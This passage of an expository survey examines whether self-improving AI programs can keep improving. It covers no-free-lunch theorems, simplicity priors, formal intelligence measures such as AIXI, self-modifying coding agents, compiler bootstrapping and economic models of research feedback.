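A method does well if it is "aligned" with P, meaning it scores highly on the functions that are likely to occur. Choosing such a method requires knowing how P differs from uniform, not just that it does. If values tend to rise from A to C, a search for a 1 should start at C, but if they tend to fall, it should start at A. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about science. The laws of nature give scientific problems a structure that favours some methods, but this is no reason to think scientists already use the best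 ones.

Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back part of the data and chooses the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst gives equally good results on new data. If all possible problems were equally likely, a self-improving program would gain nothing by keeping the rewrites that pass its tests and discarding the rest. A statistical test would still have its usual error rate, but there would be almost no real differences for it to detect. Hardly anyone doubts that choosing the best performer works better in practice, but Wolpert notes that nobody has precisely stated the assumption behind this.

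### Free lunches under a simplicity weighting

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform average over problems with one based on Solomonoff's scheme, in which each extra bit of description roughly halves a problem's weight. In each problem, a method sees the correct labels, 0 or 1, of some items and must label the rest. Every method gets half of the unseen labels wrong under the uniform average, but with enough items, some methods do better when simpler problems get more weight.

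The method used in the proof guesses 1 for all unseen labels if every label seen so far is 1, and otherwise uses a rule that is no worse than chance. "All the labels are 1" is a short description, so that problem keeps a substantial weight however many items there are. A problem in which the only 0s are among a few unseen items needs a longer description, and its weight shrinks as the number of items grows. The method therefore does slightly better than chance overall, a result Lattimore and Hutter call "extremely weak".

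They get a stronger guarantee for a method that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen. If there are n items, the method sees a small fraction θ of the labels, and the correct labelling has a complexity of k bits, its error rate is at most roughly

2k / (θn).

With ten million items, a tenth of the labels and a complexity of 5,000 bits, this is about 1 per cent. But the labels must come from a broad sample. If the items are the 16 strings of four bits and the correct label is always the first bit, a method that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably label everything 0 and get the other eight wrong. No program can always find the simplest labelling, so practical methods can only approximate one that does.

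The gain is smaller for searches. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, apply the simplicity weighting to Wolpert and Macready's setting and prove that some methods do better than others once the set of points is large enough. For example, a function that equals 1 only at the first point is simpler, and so more likely, than one that equals 1 only at some irregular position. But they also prove that the average number of tests every method needs to find the highest value grows in proportion to the number of points.

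This is because some simple functions are hard to search. A function with a single 1 among a million points takes only about 20 bits to describe, plus a constant, so functions of this type keep a fixed share of the total weight. But each 0 rules out only the point tested, so even the best method needs about 500,000 tests on average. Guessing an encryption key seems to be a search of this kind.

The average can be misleading, however. If these functions have one thousandth of the weight and a method solves every other problem at the first test, it succeeds immediately 99.9 per cent of the time, but its average is still about 500 tests for a million points and 500,000 for a billion. Everitt and colleagues caution that the constant of proportionality in their result may be extremely small, so the result doesn't rule out large differences between methods in practice.

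Wolpert objects that Kolmogorov-complexity replies to the theorems merely rest on a different assumed distribution of problems. This is true, and Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that a preference for simplicity is a bias. Whether that bias is good depends on the problems that programs face.

### Real data and neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are far simpler than random ones. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several tabular and image datasets, and for most datasets they needed far fewer bits than random labels would take. With random labels, a network can save hardly more bits than it takes to describe the network. For example, a network that takes a million bits to describe could save only about a thousandth of a bit per label on a billion random labels.

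Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still predicted well, although the images had no meaningful layout. In another experiment, versions of the language model GPT-2 with random parameters generated strings of ten symbols. Strings that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101, appeared much more often than they would by chance. Training strengthened this bias, but some of it existed before training and so must come from the network's design.

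Neural networks' preference for simple functions is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes experiments with functions of seven true-or-false inputs. Networks predicted unseen values better than chance when the function was simple, but their error rate on unseen values must average one half over all 2¹²⁸ possible functions of these inputs.

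Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are no argument against automating machine learning or science. Their evidence comes from data that people chose to collect, which may be more regular than some of the problems a self-improving program would face. But a few regular datasets are enough to refute the idea that real problems are typical of all possible ones.

They also calculate how far test results can mislead someone who chooses among many models. With 100 million models and 20,000 test examples, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen model's measured error rate is within 3.4 percentage points of its true rate. This is encouraging for a program that must choose among many rewrites. However, the calculation doesn't cover rewrites designed in response to earlier test results, and many small losses could go undetected within a 3.4-point error.

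### Where the first assumptions come from

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a program starting without assumptions cannot learn from experience which assumptions fit its world. This is because a series of problems is itself one large problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. If every possible series is equally likely, the problems solved so far provide no information about the next one.

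Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes some function that turns a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It survives a day only if it returns that day's number unchanged. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. If simple functions were more common at the start, more will pass. They suggest that chemistry gave life a similar bias toward simple functions, because molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones.

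Any preference can count as a preference for simplicity if the description language is chosen to suit it. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore favour methods that are short to describe given everything the learner can already consult, including its own code, installed software and the internet. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this ideal only if its code contains additional information about the data. A program can't create that information just by rewriting itself.

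The initial assumptions can be weak, however. Suppose a program starts with a million prediction methods, gives them equal weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Its total prediction loss, measured in bits as for the coin tosses, exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, however much data it sees. The program doesn't need to know in advance which method suits its world, but it has to run all of them, and at least one has to predict well.

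## Formal measures of intelligence as tests of improvement

A general program has no neutral standard of "better", because its average performance across problems depends on how much weight each problem gets. A formal measure of intelligence fixes these weights, so it can serve as the criterion for improvement. Whether a program can build something better than itself depends partly on the measure chosen.

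### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing, so a chess game, a maze and a bet on coin tosses all fit the same format. The score of an agent π is

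Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may involve chance if a program can compute the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
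- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests for people reward the same preference. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

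Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents by argument, without calculating scores. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in one environment but can't exploit even trivial patterns in others, so it ranks below a basic learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation. Longer memory and planning ahead both raise the score. In one example, an agent at the foot of a slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two cycles, climbing brings about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will climb only by accident.

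AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score of any agent. Before each action, it weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it explains the history so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, taking its later choices into account. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none does better on the weighted average. No program can carry out this calculation because it depends on K.

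### Consequences for a self-improving program

Scores have a ceiling below 1, so the gains in any endless series of improvements must shrink towards zero. Whether this amounts to diminishing returns depends on the scale. If the gap between a program's score and AIXI's falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and then to 1/16, the score rises by 1/8 and then by only 1/16. On a scale that counts how many times the gap has halved, each of these improvements is one unit. Nothing in the definition makes one scale more meaningful than the other.

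The series can also continue forever below the ceiling. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure that discounts distant rewards. No program reaches AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close, because a finite table can store what AIXI would do for the first k steps. For every program there is therefore a better one. The proof gives no method for filling in the table.

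The weights can make a small loss in a simple environment outweigh a large gain in a complex one. If a description of chess takes 1,000 bits, the game's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Suppose a rewrite turns a program from a beginner into a world champion at chess, lowers its reward by a millionth in one environment with a 20-bit description, and changes nothing else. The program is then less intelligent by this measure.

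A program also can't calculate its own score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates approach the true value with no limit on how long this takes. Their practical test runs agents on a random sample of environments, each a program in a very small language. The sample will almost never contain anything as complex as chess, and the results have statistical errors.

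The measure also leaves out the agent's running time. The untrained AlphaZero would score the same as the trained version if it ran its whole training before its first move. Legg and Hutter made this choice deliberately, arguing that a rat with human problem-solving ability would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. They do suggest replacing K with Levin's Kt, which would make the weights computable, but Kt counts the environment's running time, not the agent's.

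### The choice of universal machine

The weights depend on the universal machine that defines K. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter prove that some changes of machine matter a great deal.

Their basic device is an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward. In one such environment, action a leads to heaven and b to hell, and in a second the outcomes are swapped. Agent A always starts with a, and agent B with b. The table shows their scores on two machines that give the two environments opposite weights, assuming the weights of all other environments are negligible.

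| Machine | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| V | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If successive agents start with *a* in 10, 20 and then 30 per cent of runs, each does better than the last on *U* and worse on *V*.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. Switching machines changes K by at most c bits, so it can change a weight of 2^(−K) by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. Raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.999 takes a change of only about ten bits, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds.

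AIXI can go wrong in the same way. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a high weight to an environment that enforces a dogma, which can be any computable rule of behaviour. The environment looks ordinary while the agent obeys the rule, but the first deviation sends the agent to hell, where it never gets any reward. An AIXI that uses this machine obeys unless it expects almost no reward from obedience. It never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because as long as it obeys, it observes the same things whether the punishment is real or not. If the dogma predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

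AIXI defined with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with another, and any program, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Rigging the machine need not make ordinary programs much longer. For an AIXI that obeys until it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, it adds only ten bits to every program written for the original machine.

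*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can reduce AIXI's failure to learn. Exploration does not change the measure, however, so the ranking of any two agents still depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. A test that uses this criterion to avoid weighting environments would therefore never count a rewrite as better. The result makes precise Yampolskiy's remark that no change is strictly an improvement. But these environments are built around an agent's particular choices, and a program may never encounter one. In practice, as with the no-free-lunch theorems, whether a rewrite is an improvement depends on which environments are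 likely.

### AIXI as an end point

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. In one scenario, a society of programs lives in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the simulated world speeds up along with its inhabitants, they notice no change in themselves and may see only the physical world slowing down. Outside observers see the society thinking faster and faster. By a measure of intelligence that does not take running time into account, the programs have not become more intelligent.

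Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. Universal intelligence has one by construction, but on some tasks performance reaches its limit much sooner. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better than draw against that child. If most useful tasks were like this, self-improvement would soon stop helping, even if the program were still far less intelligent than AIXI. We can't determine from the definition of AIXI how many useful tasks are like this.

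Yampolskiy conjectures that self-improving systems would all converge on much the same AIXI-like design, whatever design they started from. This needs several further assumptions. A rising score with a ceiling must approach some value, but that value may lie well below the maximum if the system gets stuck. Equal scores don't imply equal programs either, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses may open in different squares. Systems that use different universal machines would also have different maxima. Even a shared design would not give the systems shared goals, because AIXI pursues whatever its reward signal rewards.

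In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use AIXI more cautiously as an end point. They describe a continuum from artificial general intelligence, at about the level of a median human, through superintelligence to AIXI. As a rough threshold for superintelligence, they suggest a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Such systems could approximate AIXI ever more closely without reaching it.

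Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI mainly as an upper bound on how much an agent can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments, and they don't apply the score literally. The bound doesn't predict how long improvement would take. Some algorithms approach AIXI as computing power grows, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether recursive improvement would lead to explosive growth, level off fairly soon, or do something in between.

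### Alexander's theorem

On another measure, an idealised program scores higher than any successor it builds, provided it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor holds no false beliefs. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, measures an agent's mathematical knowledge by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more.

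Alexander assigns ordinals to certain programs, which he calls notations. A program that stops without printing anything has the ordinal 0. A program that prints only that program has 1, one that prints only the second program has 2, and so on. A program that prints every program in this sequence has ω. In general, a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all its outputs. Only programs built up from the bottom in this way count, so a program that prints itself is not a notation.

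An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs that it knows to be notations. The agent must be truthful, which means that everything it knows is true. The theorem is that if a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X scores higher than Y. The proof has four steps:

1. From Y's code, X writes a program P that prints every notation Y would ever list. X doesn't have to run P.
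2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that P prints only notations and is therefore a notation itself.
3. P's ordinal is the smallest one above everything Y lists, which is Y's score.
4. X knows that P is a notation, so X's score is higher than P's ordinal, and hence higher than Y's.

A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, so no endless line of agents can meet these conditions. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, a biological principle that no organism fertilises itself for an endless run of generations. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the line can be. A sequence that starts at ω can drop to a million, or to a billion, and then go down one step at a time.

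The theorem also doesn't apply to two agents that each write part of the successor and keep their part secret, because neither knows the whole code. But if both agents came from one earlier agent that could work out the whole code, the successor may still score below that earlier agent. Random choices don't avoid the theorem, because X would have to know that every possible successor was truthful.

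In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is at least not inevitable. How strongly the theorem supports this conclusion depends on what the score measures. Alexander assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, however long the derivation. The parent therefore gets credit for whatever it could deduce from its child's code, much as a program in Yampolskiy's proof gets credit for whatever its successors can solve. Alexander accepts that the child may be faster and better at solving problems, and that the score measures only one aspect of an agent's abilities.

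The requirement that X know Y to be truthful is just as important. Suppose X knows its own code and writes the program P that prints every notation X would ever list. X then builds Y with all of X's knowledge plus the axiom that P is a notation. This axiom is true because X is truthful, so Y is truthful too. P's ordinal equals X's score, and Y knows that P is a notation, so Y scores higher than X.

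X has built this successor without help, and Y can build its own in the same way. The theorem implies only that X can't know that Y is truthful. Alexander similarly points out that an idealised truthful agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy is truthful, because by a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorems it can't know this about itself. A program that requires certainty about its successors must therefore accept a falling score, but it can avoid this if it acts instead on a well-founded belief in its own reliability.

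### Chollet's measure of learning ability

Universal intelligence gives the same credit for a skill that programmers built in as for one the agent learned. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. In simplified form, the score is the average over those tasks of

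generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The numerator measures how far a good solution goes beyond what the system saw in training. The denominator adds the relevant knowledge the system had at the start to the relevant information it received while learning. Other things being equal, a system that needs half as much knowledge and information to reach the same skill gets twice the score.

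Under this measure, a program that stores the answer to a puzzle becomes more skilled but doesn't score higher for learning ability, because the stored answer counts among its priors. AlphaZero's training made it far better at chess but didn't change the procedure that learned from the games. To score higher, the program would have needed a rewrite that let it learn a new game from fewer examples. That kind of gain is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because a better learner may also learn more from its own attempts at rewriting.

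Chollet defines his quantities using algorithmic complexity, so a program can only estimate them. His formula also leaves out computing time, although he suggests it could be added. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks, and if that range doesn't include writing better programs, a high score is only indirect evidence that a system can write them.

### Scoring a program by its descendants

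A direct way to measure a program's ability to produce good successors is to let it produce some and test them. Many systems use a shortcut instead. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. Because editing its own code is a coding task, the paper treats higher scores on coding tests as evidence of a greater capacity for self-improvement.

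*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports that an agent's own test score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. It proposes scoring an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tests, its child 10 of 20, and its grandchild 18 of 30. The agent's own score is 40 per cent, but its clade's is 32 of 60, or 53 per cent. It would therefore rank above an agent that passes half its tests but has produced only worse versions, because that agent's clade score is below 50 per cent.

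The search starts with one agent and grows a family tree. At each step, it either has an existing agent write a modified version of itself or tests an agent on one more task. It favours clades with high success rates, with some randomness so that it also sometimes picks clades with few tests.

In one experiment, the researchers compared this search with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as a system that promotes the best-scoring agent to write the next version. The task was to repair 60 real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified collection. The first agent repaired 40 per cent of them.

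| Method | Success rate of final agent | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, so the success rates alone don't show that the clade score finds better agents. The reduction in computing time is more impressive.

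The researchers also took an agent that the search had developed with the language model GPT-5-mini, switched it to the stronger GPT-5, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related collection of problems. It matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents at the time. The improvements therefore did not depend entirely on the model used to find them, though the two collections partly overlap.

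The paper also contains a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true clade scores could simulate Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. But the true score depends on descendants that don't exist yet. A new agent has none, so the search must rely on the agent's own test results, the poor guide that the clade score was meant to replace. The estimate improves only as the search builds and tests more of the agent's descendants.

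## One-time and compounding gains, from compilers to AI research

An agent with a high clade score has produced good descendants so far, but its next ones may be no better. How far a series of improvements goes depends largely on whether the gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes the next one larger or lets it be made faster or with fewer resources. The usual example of a gain that doesn't compound is a compiler that compiles itself.

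### The self-compiling compiler

A compiler translates the text that programmers write into instructions for a processor. An optimising compiler also looks for faster instructions that do the same job. A compiler is a program too, so it can compile its own source text and may run faster as a result. Compiling the same text again brings no further gain, because the faster compiler produces the same instructions as before.

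To see why this fails, let S be the source text of a new optimising compiler and B an older compiler that translates correctly but produces slow code.

1. B compiles S and produces C₁. C₁ follows the rules in S, so it writes fast code, but it runs slowly because B wrote its instructions.
2. C₁ compiles S and produces C₂, which follows the same rules and also runs fast.
3. C₂ compiles S and produces C₃. Since C₁ and C₂ follow the same rules and start from the same text, their outputs are the same, and C₃ is identical to C₂.

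If C₁ needs 100 seconds to compile S, C₂ might need only 80. C₃ and every later version will also need 80, because C₂ is a fixed point, meaning that it compiles S into an exact copy of itself. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, goes through these three stages and then checks that the results of the last two match. A mismatch usually means that one of the compilers compiled S incorrectly.

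Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler compiling itself in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so when it compiles itself, it runs faster but makes the same decisions. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also used compilers as an example in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes the essay as examining the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves.

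Yudkowsky points out an exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until it runs out of time. A faster version searches further and may find more. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and it therefore finds 20 per cent more optimisations, the total gain is 24 per cent after the second pass and 24.8 per cent after the third, and never exceeds 25 per cent.

Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20 per cent from the first pass and 3 per cent from the second, after which the gains soon shrink to zero. Neither he nor Yudkowsky measured these figures. A compiler without a time limit would gain nothing from the second pass.

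### How gains add up

Let sₙ be a program's speed after n rounds of improvement, and let gₙ be the gain in the next round as a fraction of that speed. In the simplest case, each gain is a fixed multiple k of the one before:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ(1 + gₙ), gₙ₊₁ = k gₙ.

For the ordinary compiler, k is 0. In Yampolskiy's example, k is 0.15, so the final speed is 1.2 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × …, or about 1.24 times the original speed. The table compares this with three other patterns that also start with a 20 per cent gain.

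| Gain in each round | Speed after ten rounds | Later rounds | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the previous gain | 1.24 times | Almost no change | A faster program finds little that a slower one missed |
| 20% divided by the number of the round | 1.75 times | No limit, but about 65,000 rounds to reach 10 times | Improvements get harder to find but never run out |
| Always 20% | 6.2 times | Exponential growth | Each version finds as much to improve as the last |
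| 10% larger than the previous gain | 15.6 times | Faster than exponential growth | Each version is better at finding improvements |

Diminishing gains therefore don't always imply a limit. It depends on how quickly they diminish, and ten rounds of data might not be enough to distinguish a total that levels off from one that keeps growing slowly.

The table counts rounds, not time. If a program that is 1.2 times faster also completes its next round 1.2 times sooner, and the first round takes time T, then all the rounds together take

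T + T/1.2 + T/1.2² + … = 6T.

With a steady gain of 20 per cent per round, the program would become infinitely fast within six times the length of the first round. Physical limits would stop it before then, but a fixed delay could slow the gains much sooner. Suppose the first round takes ten days, including a test that always takes one day. No later round can be shorter than a day, so growth approaches 20 per cent a day, which is extremely fast but still exponential, and the program never becomes infinitely fast.

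In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares the compiler to someone who buys a single bond. A person who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond with a 5 per cent coupon then earns $100,500 a year, but the extra $500 leads to no further increase unless they invest it. If someone holds $100,000 in these bonds and reinvests 80 per cent of the coupons, the investment grows by 4 per cent a year and is worth about $711,000 after 50 years.

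He also imagines chip designers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. If they need 18 months of their own time to double the speed of chips, the first doubling takes 18 months of calendar time, the next takes nine, and the infinite series of doublings fits into three years. He does not consider this realistic, and uses it only to show how feedback changes the shape of a growth curve. A difficult problem would also delay these designers much less than it would people. After six doublings, ten years of their work would take about eight weeks of calendar time.

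### The proportionality thesis and returns on reinvestment

The philosopher David Chalmers made explicit the assumption that would let intelligence keep growing. His proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is that within a certain class of systems, a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. As Yampolskiy describes the argument, if one AI system can design a slightly more capable one, the thesis implies that the new system can do the same, and after enough generations the result is superintelligent.

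Whether growth is unlimited depends largely on the thesis. Suppose a system with an intelligence of 100, on some scale, can design one with 101. If the thesis holds, the next scores are 102, 103 and so on without limit, reaching 200 after 100 generations. But if each extra point in the designer adds only 0.9 points to the system it designs, the gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the scores never reach 110.

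The thesis also depends on the scale used, since equal steps can't continue forever on a scale that has a maximum, such as universal intelligence. It doesn't cover how long each generation takes to design the next.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report frames the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improvements to improve itself. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, though he does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

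In 1942, the first human-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction ran with a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes. The output grew this slowly because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but the delay can change the speed of growth by a factor of more than a thousand.

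He sets out three positions on the value of k for AI:

- If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Most search problems require exponentially more work for each further gain, so w units of work bring a return of only about log w.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI raises economic growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and any one AI system would contribute little compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
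- If k is far above 1, a single system could improve very quickly. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in intelligence, and that people have achieved all their compounding progress without redesigning their brains.

The logarithmic argument is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that a program can do only one batch of work. Suppose the program does 1,000 units of work and adds the result to its capacity. With natural logarithms, its return rises from 6.908 to 6.915 and then hardly changes. But if it can do another 1,000 units every day, its total return after 1,000 days is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and keeps growing very slowly without limit.

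The evolutionary argument is also incomplete, because an improvement may be harder or easier for a programmer than for natural selection. Yudkowsky's report presents measuring these returns as an open problem.

### Changing the method of search

The compiler is a poor model of a researcher because its function is fixed. A researcher can try a different method of searching for ideas when one stops working. A program that designs AI systems could likewise write a successor with new search methods, and that successor might find improvements that its parent would have missed however fast it ran. But a simple check like GCC's no longer works, because a better successor is supposed to behave differently.

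A program that can change its own method may still stop improving. Lenat's Eurisko, built in the 1980s, used heuristics to solve problems and to suggest new heuristics, and it could apply the second kind to themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Eurisko won a championship in a war game about designing space fleets, though Lenat helped it by removing bad heuristics. It stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people search efficiently.

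Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and developed early forms of hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, but the team never became exceptionally productive, and it broke up in the 1970s after losing most of its funding. Yudkowsky argues that this happened because the tools gave only a small advantage, perhaps 10 per cent, and people still did most of the work of improving them. Hanson considers that figure far too low for modern computer tools. He argues that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which a small team can't supply.

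### AlphaEvolve and the size of the bottleneck

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs, and scores the changes with automatic tests. It sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

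By these figures, the routine took only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that. The gain feeds back, since a later AlphaEvolve can use a model that trained slightly faster. But a 1 per cent saving is unlikely to make AlphaEvolve much better at finding the next improvement.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the general pattern, which they call a growth spurt. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, progress may accelerate for a while and then stall, because the remaining parts take up a growing share of the total. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. A part can also be close to its own limit, as with a program that already uses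 a chip at 50 per cent efficiency and so can at most double its speed.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Economists and other researchers usually treat AI progress as continuous, without separate rounds. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability requires half as much computation for training. Suppose A grows at the rate

dA/dt = cAᵖ,

where p measures how strongly past progress speeds up new progress. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* contains a proof that growth of this type reaches infinity in a finite time if p is above 1, but not if p is 1 or less and c stays bounded. If A starts at 1 and c is 0.2 a year, A reaches 4 after ten years when p is 1/2, and about 7.4 when p is 1. When p is 2, it becomes infinite after five years.

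Cunningham and colleagues use the same threshold. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model, p has two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which can be negative if the easy discoveries come first. The other is the effect of AI, since better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find better algorithms. Studies of industries such as agriculture and semiconductors put the direct effect well below 1, so acceleration would have to come from AI or from some other feedback.

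To compare the condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. This means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems.
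- The effect of capability on research is the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises research productivity. This is the hardest to measure.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6. In the long run, one extra point would lead to about 0.6 of a further point, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points, including the first.

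If the product is below 1 and the number of researchers and chips is fixed, algorithms keep improving without hitting a ceiling, but at a declining percentage rate. In practice these inputs are growing quickly, with the total stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year, so capabilities can rise fast even if the feedback from AI is weak.

The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but cite another estimate of a tenfold annual increase. If research effort still triples, the higher figure would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in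 six months.

In a note on the paper for METR, two of its contributors call the calibration "very loose". They list several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What developers' figures measure

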